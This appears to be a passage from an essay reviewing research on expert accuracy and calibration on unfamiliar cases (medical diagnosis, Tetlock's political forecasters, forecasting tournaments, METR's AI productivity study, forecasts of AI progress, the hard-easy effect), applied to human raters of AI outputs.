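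The 8% rate of important disagreement can hide a much larger loss of accuracy on unusual scans, because it is an average over all scans and most are probably routine. The comparison may also make the specialists look more accurate than they are, since a second reader can have more information about the patient and more reason to look for a mistake. Like the Swiss experiment, it tests in only one direction. A fairer test would also have the neuroradiologists read chest or joint scans.

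### Are Microsoft's two scores comparable?

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* comparing physicians with the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians with textbooks and online references were right on 36% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and that physicians were right on 47% of a separate set of more typical emergency cases. The 11-point difference may not show how much a case's difficulty lowers accuracy.

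In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the physician starts with a short summary of the case and then asks questions or orders tests. A language model with access to the full case supplies the answers, and makes up a realistic result when the case doesn't contain one. Another model compares the physician's final diagnosis with the known one and scores it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct.

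The complex cases come from published case conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital, while the emergency cases come from hospital records that read more like discharge summaries. A hospital record may list several problems instead of building towards a single diagnosis as a published case does, which could make the expected answer harder to match even when the patient is ordinary. The records may also contain fewer test results, so the model has to invent more of them.

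The comparison also depends on whether physicians could use references. Without them, physicians got only 22% of the complex cases right. EconoTimes doesn't break down the emergency results by access to references. If the 47% came from physicians working without them, it should be compared with the 22%, and the gap is 25 points instead of 11. If different physicians took the two sets, differences in skill could also explain part of the gap.

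MAI-DxO's scores are another reason for caution. It was right on 83% of the complex cases and 80% of the emergency ones, so the supposedly ordinary emergency cases were no easier for the AI system. Perhaps it is much better than generalists at recalling rare diseases. Or perhaps the ordinary cases have vaguer answers, in which case the physicians' 47% understates how well they handle such patients. We can't tell from these two scores which explanation is right.

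The study varied both the difficulty and the familiarity of its cases. According to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, the physicians were mostly family doctors and general internists, and each worked alone. One patient kept falling, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and missing teeth. The diagnosis was scurvy, and the clues were an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. A family doctor may have read about scurvy without ever seeing a patient who has it.

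In a hospital, specialists or a team would usually take over cases like these. The 36% therefore measures generalists' accuracy on cases they would normally refer, not doctors' accuracy on hard cases in general. The study didn't have relevant specialists work on the same cases, so it doesn't show how much of the failure came from unfamiliarity.

### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. The outcomes included academic success, reoffending and violence. Kahneman and Klein recount that the models were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

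In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared clinicians' judgments with formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the clinicians in a third to nearly half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly lost in only 6% to 16%. In many of the rest the two did about equally well, so the formulas' advantage is weaker than its reputation suggests. Formulas are also cheaper to use than clinicians.

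These studies provide little direct evidence about unfamiliar cases. Most compared two ways of judging the same cases, and many of those cases were of a kind the clinicians saw regularly. The studies show that accuracy can be low on familiar cases too, so a poor score on unfamiliar ones doesn't by itself mean that accuracy has dropped.

Kahneman and Klein argue that results like these arise more because the available cues predict outcomes poorly than because people reason badly. A formula can detect weak cues and apply them consistently, which people struggle to do, but even its forecasts may not be very good. On this view, such results don't show that a formula would also outperform a fire commander or a neonatal nurse, who have much stronger cues to work with.

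This seems mostly right, but one of the studies they describe suggests that some of the error comes from the judges themselves. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic from scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. The patients already had independent diagnoses. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from the scores. He then compared each clinician with the matching formula on new patients, and the formula was almost always more accurate.

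The formula used no information the clinician lacked, and the environment was the same for both. But the formula removed inconsistency, since a person who sees the same scores twice may reach two different verdicts. A weak environment can't explain the error caused by that inconsistency.

Formulas have trouble with unfamiliar cases too. Meehl gives the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula fails because nobody in the data behind it had a broken leg, but a person can see at once what the injury means. This advantage depends on recognising which unusual facts matter, and a clinician who treats every patient as an exception would do better to follow the formula.

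### Do written cases make doctors look worse than they are?

A practising doctor can examine the patient, order tests, look things up and ask a colleague. Studies that use written cases or single photographs prevent some or all of this, so they may underestimate doctors' accuracy. Groh and colleagues attribute dermatologists' low scores in their own experiment partly to working from one image and partly to typing an answer instead of choosing from a list.

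References helped physicians in the Microsoft study, who scored 36% on the complex cases with them and 22% without. In an earlier and even stricter version of the study, 21 generalists with no search engines, textbooks or colleagues solved 19.9% of the cases, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

Doctors sometimes perform almost as well on written cases as they do in the clinic, though. In an experiment that John Peabody and colleagues reported in 2004, doctors saw trained actors posing as patients and also worked through matching cases on paper. They completed 73% of the recommended steps with the actors and 68% on paper. These scores measure overall quality of care, not just diagnosis, and the conditions were common. The results suggest that doctors score a few points lower on paper for routine work, but the gap could differ for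 rare diseases.

The objection also applies less to the gap in accuracy between easier and harder cases than to the accuracy scores themselves. The 118 internists read both kinds of case in the same format, so a handicap that affected both equally would not change the gap. In practice, the gap would shrink only if tests and colleagues helped more on hard cases than on easy ones. They may well do so, since a doctor who recognises a heart attack at once has little to look up.

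Unpublished data from an emergency department in Basel, cited by Hertwig and colleagues, suggest that a large gap can remain even with all this help. Doctors there misdiagnosed about 53% of patients with vague complaints, compared with fewer than 10% of patients overall. When the physicians worked from written histories, their first diagnosis was right for 34% of the vague cases on average, against 47% in the department. The two figures come from different sets of patients, so the 13-point difference only suggests that the help improves accuracy.

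These patients were difficult more than they were unfamiliar. Emergency department staff see vague complaints constantly, because up to a fifth of their elderly patients have them. Tiredness is hard to use as a cue because so many illnesses cause it.

Tests and colleagues also can't help a doctor who doesn't ask for them. Before seeing the definitive test results, the 118 internists could request further help. They asked for more reference material on the harder cases, but those who were more confident asked for fewer extra tests, and confidence was barely lower on the cases that nearly everyone got wrong.

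The skin experiment gives mixed evidence on this point. Primary-care physicians were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist, so some of them apparently noticed that their judgment was less reliable. But dermatologists were less likely to ask for a biopsy on dark skin for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that can look like ordinary inflammation, and more likely to ask for one for atopic dermatitis or pityriasis rosea, neither of which is dangerous. Unfamiliarity seems to have affected the decision to test as well as the diagnosis.

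Consulting colleagues can help a great deal when clinicians make different mistakes. In Groh and colleagues' data, a single dermatologist's first diagnosis was right 27% of the time, while the most common first diagnosis among all the dermatologists who saw an image was right 48% of the time. Wrong answers are spread across many diseases, so the right one can get the most votes without a majority. But for 23% of the images, no dermatologist listed the right disease, so more votes from the same people couldn't have produced it.

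Like the doctors in these experiments, and unlike a doctor in a hospital, a feedback rater usually sees a fixed text and can't order a test that would settle the question. Pooling judgments also works less well for raters. When they choose between two answers, everyone who is wrong votes for the same one, so their mistakes can't be spread across several answers.

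## Do specialists forecast better inside their own field?

In the skin experiment, dermatologists' first diagnosis was right about twice as often as primary-care physicians', so a dermatologist could lose a good deal of accuracy by moving to another specialty. Political and economic forecasters may have much less to lose by leaving their field. In the best-known study of them, specialists predicted events in their own field no better than educated people from other fields did, and simple formulas matched or beat both groups.

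### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He followed their predictions for nearly 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, put the total at 82,361 forecasts. Other accounts give 28,000 or 29,000, probably because they count each question once, while a typical question required three probabilities.

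For example, a question might be whether a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. The forecaster divided ten points among the three outcomes. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock then scored calibration and discrimination separately. Tetlock also compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee that gives every outcome a one-in-three chance. The chimpanzee has no discrimination, but it is perfectly calibrated because exactly one of the three outcomes happens each time.

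An overconfident expert can score worse than the chimpanzee despite knowing more. Consider a specialist who always puts 70% on one outcome and 15% on each of the other two, while the chimpanzee gives each a one-third chance. Summing the squared errors across the three outcomes, where lower is better, the specialist scores 0.135 when the favoured outcome happens and 1.235 when it doesn't. The chimpanzee always scores 0.667, so the specialist must be right more than about 52% of the time to beat it. A specialist who is right 45% of the time picks better than chance but averages a worse score of 0.740. Stating 45% instead of 70% would lower that average to 0.646, slightly better than the chimpanzee's.

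Tetlock's experts forecast no better inside their specialty than outside it, and they barely beat random guessing. Most had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years' experience. Like the chess experiment on openings, comparing forecasts inside and outside a specialty helps separate familiarity from difficulty, because a specialist on China can be an outsider on Canada and vice versa.

Some knowledge did help, as Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the professionals. But Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock as saying that the predictive benefit of more knowledge diminishes "disconcertingly quickly", so that leading scholars may judge a new situation no better than attentive newspaper readers.

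Extra knowledge can even make some errors worse. In a summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that forecasters overestimated the probability of change from the status quo, and that specialists did this more than outsiders. One likely reason is that specialists can imagine more ways for things to change. Tetlock asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then asked again with the possibilities split into detailed scenarios. Their probabilities added up to 1.0 the first time and to an average of 1.58 the second. LeCompte reports that imagining scenarios affected specialists more than outsiders.

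The forecasters' style of thinking mattered more than their field. Tetlock borrowed the terms *foxes*, for people who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, and *hedgehogs*, for people who apply one big idea everywhere. Foxes were more accurate. When events surprised them, they revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, while hedgehogs revised theirs by 19%. But even foxes were less accurate than simple rules, such as predicting that the recent past would continue.

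### How much skill was there to lose?

Tetlock's result could suggest that expertise transfers perfectly to other fields. A better explanation is that the specialists had little forecasting skill beyond what other educated people had, so leaving their field cost them little. Let $A_{\text{in}}$ be a judge's accuracy on familiar cases, $A_{\text{out}}$ the same judge's accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and $A_0$ the accuracy of someone with no relevant skill. The loss is $A_{\text{in}} - A_{\text{out}}$. If the judge does at least as well as the unskilled person on unfamiliar cases, then

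$$A_{\text{in}} - A_{\text{out}} \le A_{\text{in}} - A_0$$

For a feedback rater who must choose between two answers, chance accuracy, $A_0$, is 50%. A specialist who is right 85% of the time on familiar outputs could therefore lose up to 35 percentage points on unfamiliar ones, while one who is right 54% of the time could lose only 4. The loss can be larger if misleading cues push accuracy below chance, which can happen when a wrong answer looks more polished than the right one.

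If specialists and generalists do equally well, a developer has to check both against known answers to learn whether the generalists are good or the specialists are bad. This check matters most when raters are in effect forecasting. A chemist comparing two explanations of a known reaction can use knowledge that past results have tested. Judging which of two research plans is more promising is closer to the political forecasting that Tetlock's experts found so hard, where the available cues can be poor.

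Tetlock's result has limits. In *Tackling Tetlock* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that the study left out questions experts would find too easy. He reads it as showing that experts are overconfident about contested questions, not that they are wrong about what their field agrees on. This seems right, and Tetlock himself rejects the idea that subject experts are useless. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he says only that on some kinds of question they know less than they think or struggle to beat simple benchmarks.

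Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, argues that the result should have surprised nobody, because area experts are trained to learn facts, not to turn them into predictions. He thinks Tetlock should have looked for people who knew theories and methods instead. He supports this argument partly with the record of his own forecasting models, so he isn't neutral, but it is useful to distinguish knowing a lot about China from predicting what its government will do.

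The experts also had little reason to try hard. The study had no public winners or losers, and Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). Collins adds that the experts probably gave many of their answers without much thought.

### What training and scoring changed

In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence community started a tournament with better incentives. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers, scored them with the Brier score, and showed them updated rankings as questions closed. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years.

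On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were overconfident by only 2.1 percentage points, although the agency had chosen questions that were hard to predict. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training in probability. The training included a warning about overconfidence and a practice test with feedback.

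| | Mean confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training and teamwork together removed most of the overconfidence but raised accuracy by only about 3 points. A developer who gave raters a similar course might get more accurate confidence ratings but not many more correct choices. Even untrained people working alone were fairly well calibrated, so some of the improvement over Tetlock's earlier experts probably came from the scoring, the rankings, the type of question or the people who volunteered. The experiment can't separate these factors because they applied to every group.

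Events that forecasters rated 100% likely happened only 84% of the time, less often than events they rated 95% likely. Their most confident forecasts were least reliable soon after a question opened, when they had the least information. Extra years in the tournament didn't improve calibration.

Moore and colleagues also asked forecasters to rate their expertise on each question from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to accuracy or calibration. This agrees with Tetlock's finding, but it is weaker evidence because people were rating themselves, and in the third year they rated their confidence in the forecast instead of their expertise. Forecasters could also skip a question and receive their group's median score, which encouraged them to answer only when they expected to do better than others. People who felt they knew too little may have skipped the question, so the data may contain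 few forecasts by people who knew almost nothing.

The largest gains came from combining forecasts well. Tetlock and colleagues credit training, teamwork and recruitment with improvements of about 10% each, and statistical methods for pooling forecasts with another 35% over a simple average. Each year the project also put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them *superforecasters*. Their accuracy held up the following year, so it wasn't mainly luck. This supports choosing judges by their past scores instead of their job titles, at least when new questions resemble the old ones.

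### Forecasts of common and rare events

Moore and colleagues compare their forecasters with American meteorologists, who are famous for good calibration. In a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, the meteorologists' next-day forecasts of rain or snow had an average Brier score of 0.13. The tournament forecasters averaged 0.14 in the last week of each question and 0.10 on the last day. The comparison favors the tournament forecasters, because by then the answers to many questions were nearly clear.

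Rain is an almost ideal subject for learning to forecast. The forecaster states a probability, finds out the next day whether it rained, and can then try again. Hail offers far fewer chances to practice, and Kahneman and Klein give it as an example of weather that forecasters predict less well.

Rare events also make scores misleading. If hail falls on one day in 100, someone who says every day that it certainly won't hail is right 99% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.01. That looks much better than the meteorologists' 0.13 for rain, but it takes no skill and would never warn anyone. To measure a forecaster's skill, we have to compare the forecasts with a simple rule for the same events. The same problem arises when raters check outputs for a rare kind of error, because a rater who approves everything can look very accurate.

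### When conditions change

Few experts had faced a situation like the COVID-19 pandemic before. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the British public to predict four measures of the pandemic's impact by the end of the year. Each person also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

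If the experts had been well calibrated, about three of their four ranges would have contained the answer. On average only 1.8 did, and the experts substantially underestimated the size of the pandemic. The public did worse, including the quarter who scored highest on a test of numeracy, so expertise helped here even though the experts were overconfident. The survey is a small test because all four figures concerned one pandemic, and someone who underestimated its spread would probably get several of them wrong. It also didn't compare the experts with a simple formula, so it doesn't show whether their judgment improved on extrapolation.

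In forecasting tournaments that began in spring 2020, teams of social scientists received historical data and then predicted monthly changes in matters such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. Igor Grossmann and colleagues reported the results in 2023. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts covering a year. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as the historical mean or a straight-line trend, or than the pooled forecasts of 802 members of the public.

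Unlike Tetlock, Grossmann and colleagues found that teams with expertise in the subject they were forecasting did better than other teams, as did interdisciplinary teams and those that used simpler models and past data. The teams chose which subjects to forecast, so specialists may have differed from the others in more than their knowledge. The comparison with the public was also a little unfair to the teams, because pooling 802 people's forecasts cancels many individual errors, a benefit a single team doesn't get. The results suggest that specialists can forecast better than other scientists and still do no better than a straight-line extrapolation.

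A straight-line forecast can still mislead in unfamiliar conditions. Bueno de Mesquita notes that statistical forecasts do badly after a fundamental break from the past, because the earlier relationships no longer hold. A specialist could in principle recognise such a break and know what it changes, as in Meehl's example of the man with a broken leg. But in these studies, specialists often predicted breaks that didn't happen or misjudged the size of the one that did.

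### Predicting what AI does to one's own work

Software developers in 2025 had years of experience with their own projects but relatively little with AI tools. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well developers and others could predict the tools' effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

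| | Predicted or estimated change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, before seeing results | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, before seeing results | −38% |
| Developers, before starting | −24% |
| Developers, after finishing | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The outside experts had a detailed description of the study, and the researchers offered up to $50 for an accurate prediction. Their predictions still missed the measured result by 57 or 58 percentage points, while a prediction that AI would make no difference would have missed by 19. In earlier experiments, AI had sped up coding tasks by 21% and 56%, and the experts may have relied on such results. But those tasks were artificial, and at least one was much simpler than maintaining a project with a million lines of code.

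The developers' mistake is more surprising because they had done the work themselves. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. They may have been excellent at writing code for these projects but had no way to learn how to estimate the time they saved. A rater who uses an AI assistant would have the same difficulty judging whether it made their ratings faster or better.

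All these predictions concern one average, so the trial can't show how well economists or machine-learning researchers forecast in general. It does show a *shared error*, a mistake that many people make in the same direction. Averaging the economists' and machine-learning experts' predictions would have given about −38.5%, which is no improvement. The measured slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but each group had expected a speedup, so even a 2% slowdown would be in the opposite direction.

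The result applies to the tools of February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but it couldn't produce a reliable estimate because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of doing them without AI (METR, 2026). One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20.

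The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report their time. For ten developers from the original trial, the raw estimate was that AI cut task time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster. Experts who had predicted a large time saving in 2025 may have been wrong mainly about the date.

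### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress has departed from past trends often enough to test whether specialists foresee changes earlier than good general forecasters do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects), QuALITY (understanding long texts) and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

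| What happened | Chance given by domain experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. This may not mean that the experts understood the field better, because on two climate questions domain experts overestimated progress by more than superforecasters did. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual cost was about $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected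 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, so their advantage on AI may come partly from a general tendency to expect a lot from technology. LeCompte's summary describes the same tendency among Tetlock's specialists. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own domain were about equally accurate, and differences among the groups weren't statistically significant. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individuals were less accurate than rules that predicted no change or continued the current trend.

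Those rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

In another comparison, feedback seems to have helped specialists more than general forecasters. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated it. Perhaps the researchers knew enough about the systems to understand why the first forecasts had failed. But the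 comparison covers only a few tests over two years, so the difference could also reflect who happened to take part.

More recent forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high on one programming test and too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%.

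The same people were much less accurate about AI revenue and public opinion. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from on these questions. An outdated starting figure also explains some of the revenue error. Their accuracy on test scores evidently didn't carry over to sales or public opinion, even though all three concern AI.

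Long-range forecasts are harder to score. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven famous mathematical problems. Levent Alpöge released its proof, made with Claude's help, in November 2026, about a year after the panel's report, and the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that several independent checking programs had accepted it. This doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but the forecast covered some 15 years, and few of the experts can have expected a proof so soon.

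People who expect very fast progress can also overestimate it. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI quickly takes over AI research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecasters checked their own predictions and judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the predicted speed.

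## Does confidence fall when accuracy falls?

A developer who can't check a rater's answer can still ask how sure the rater is. If confidence fell as far as accuracy on unfamiliar outputs, developers could find many bad judgments by looking for low confidence. In experiments, people tend to become less confident as questions get harder, but their confidence often falls less than half as far as their accuracy.

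### The hard-easy effect

In the 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. People chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) summarise 16 of these experiments in *Calibration of Probabilities*. The share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%.

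People were less confident on harder tests, but their confidence didn't fall as much as their accuracy. Across the experiments, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Yet people were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on very easy ones, with the change coming when they got roughly 75% to 80% of the answers right. Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect*.

Two of the tasks were nearly impossible. In one, people guessed whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch, and were right 53% of the time. In the other, people used charts of share prices to predict whether each share would be up or down three weeks later, and were right 47% of the time. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found no sign of calibration in either task.

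Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that answers given 90% confidence are typically right about 75% of the time, and that people were wrong on about 20% of the answers they called certain. People were willing to bet money on those answers.

Early experiments often sorted questions into easy and hard by how many people got them right, which exaggerates the effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, avoided this by setting the difficulty in advance. Most of their 500 questions asked which of two places had more people, and the rest compared distances or dates. A question counted as hard if the two numbers being compared were close. People got 81.4% of the easy questions right and 57.8% of the hard ones.

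Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then measured how far confidence moved for each point that accuracy moved. If $c$ is mean confidence and $a$ is the share right, a person's sensitivity to difficulty is

$$S = \frac{c_{\text{easy}} - c_{\text{hard}}}{a_{\text{easy}} - a_{\text{hard}}}$$

A score of 1 means that confidence falls exactly as far as accuracy, and 0 means that it doesn't fall at all.

| | Right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Sensitivity |
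|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 untrained people | 68% | 74% | 5.7 points | 0.37 |
| 15 people trained in calibration | 68% | 65% | −2.9 points | 0.30 |
| 8 people who had studied calibration | 75% | 68% | −6.8 points | 0.60 |

The eight specialists, who included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, knew that people tend to be overconfident, and they overcorrected for it. Their confidence was the most sensitive to difficulty, but it still moved only 60% as far as it should have. The trained group had earlier received feedback on their calibration over several long sessions, which seems to have lowered their confidence in general without helping them tell hard questions from easy ones.

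Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that the trained group looked well calibrated mainly because the test was about as hard as its practice tests. A developer could similarly overestimate raters who score well on familiar test items. In their training experiments, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that calibration skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

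Most of this evidence concerns difficult questions, not unfamiliar ones. One experiment in the 1976 review comes closer to testing expertise. Psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge, and their accuracy (76%) and calibration were the same on both. Knowing the field apparently didn't help them judge the limits of their knowledge any better than their accuracy would predict. But general-knowledge questions aren't very unfamiliar to graduate students, so the result may not hold for cases that only look familiar.

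### Why a wrong answer can feel right

People can't observe their own accuracy while judging, so they have to infer it. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that people respond too much to the *strength* of evidence, meaning how striking it is, and too little to its *weight*, meaning how reliable it is.

Suppose a coin lands on one of its sides 60% of the time, and a judge has to say which side. If either side was equally likely to be the favoured one at the start, four heads in five flips gives a 77% probability that the coin favours heads, and 12 heads in 20 gives 84%. A judge who looks mainly at the proportion of heads will be more confident after the five flips, because 80% is more lopsided than 60%, even though the evidence is weaker. A rater who reads a polished proof and checks three of its lines is in a similar position, with a strong impression based on very little evidence.

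Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued in 1978 that experience can also raise confidence without improving judgment. Like the personnel manager in Hogarth's later example, people rarely learn how the options they rejected would have turned out, so they accumulate successes even if their method of choosing adds little.

Evidence from medicine fits both ideas. In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 articles in which clinicians or students reported their confidence in a diagnosis. They conclude that confidence depends more on years of experience and the amount of information gathered, while accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information. In one study they cite, clinicians became more confident when they received extra patient details that had no diagnostic value.

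Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, asked 157 dermatologists and residents to choose among six diagnoses for difficult images of dark spots on the face. The most experienced doctors were much more confident than the least experienced but almost no more accurate. Doctors with less than a year's practice in using a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, felt confident in 28% of their diagnoses and got 47.7% right. Those with more than eight years' practice felt confident in 64.5% and got 49.1% right.

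Training can also change accuracy and confidence separately. In an experiment described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people judged profiles from a personality test. Those who practised for accuracy improved from 67% to 73% correct, while their confidence stayed at 78%. Those who practised for calibration lowered their confidence from 78% to 74%, while their accuracy stayed at 68%.

Confidence can also stay high when accuracy falls because people often need the same knowledge to doubt an answer as to get it right. The mathematician described earlier, who accepts a theorem in a setting where it fails, has no reason to feel less sure than usual. Learning that the theorem fails there would correct both the judgment and the confidence.

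Experts can be confident and wrong inside their own fields too. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts with nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Compared with nonexperts, the experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers. But when experts were wrong, they were at least as confident as nonexperts who were wrong. An expert's confidence is therefore more trustworthy on average, mostly because the expert is right more often, but it is little help in spotting the expert's mistakes.

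### Could noise and trick questions explain the effect?

Several researchers attribute the hard-easy effect more to the experiments than to the people in them. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, argued that people whose beliefs are perfectly calibrated can still look overconfident if they make random errors when turning those beliefs into numbers.

A hypothetical rater knows the right answer to 100 comparisons and guesses on another 100. The rater privately feels 100% sure of the first set and 50% sure of the second, which is perfect calibration. But on half of the comparisons in each set, the rater's stated confidence is off by 20 points. Because the scale runs from 50% to 100%, these errors can only raise stated confidence on guesses and lower it on known answers.

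| | Right | Private confidence | Mean stated confidence | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Known answers | 100% | 100% | 90% | −10 points |

The rater now shows a hard-easy effect despite having no bias. Real errors are probably smaller than in this example. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, cites estimates of the errors' variance between 0.015 and 0.03. If errors of that size follow a bell curve and the scale cuts them off at 50%, a pure guesser would look overconfident by about 5 to 7 points.

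Luck can produce the same pattern. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, imagine people who would all get 75% right in the long run and all state 75% confidence. On a short test, some will happen to score 80% and look underconfident by 5 points, and others will score 70% and look overconfident by 5. Anyone who sorts people or questions by their scores will find that low scores go with overconfidence.

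Merkle shows how general this is. Let $d$ be the share right on a test and $f$ the mean confidence, so that overconfidence is $f - d$. Across a series of tests,

$$\operatorname{cov}(d,\, f-d) = \operatorname{cov}(d,f) - \operatorname{var}(d)$$

The hard-easy effect means that this quantity is negative, and it is always negative if confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test. Accuracy usually varies more, partly because each answer is either right or wrong, while confidence can take values in between. Even someone perfectly calibrated on every question would show the effect across tests, so Merkle concludes that the effect is not evidence of how people form their confidence.

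The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people appear. Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger by picking the more familiar name, and this works for 80% of all pairs. On a random sample of pairs, 80% confidence would be about right. But a researcher who wants an interesting quiz might choose pairs where the rule fails for half of the questions. The same person would then be right only 50% of the time and look overconfident by 30 points. Lichtenstein and colleagues themselves warned about such questions, and gave the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

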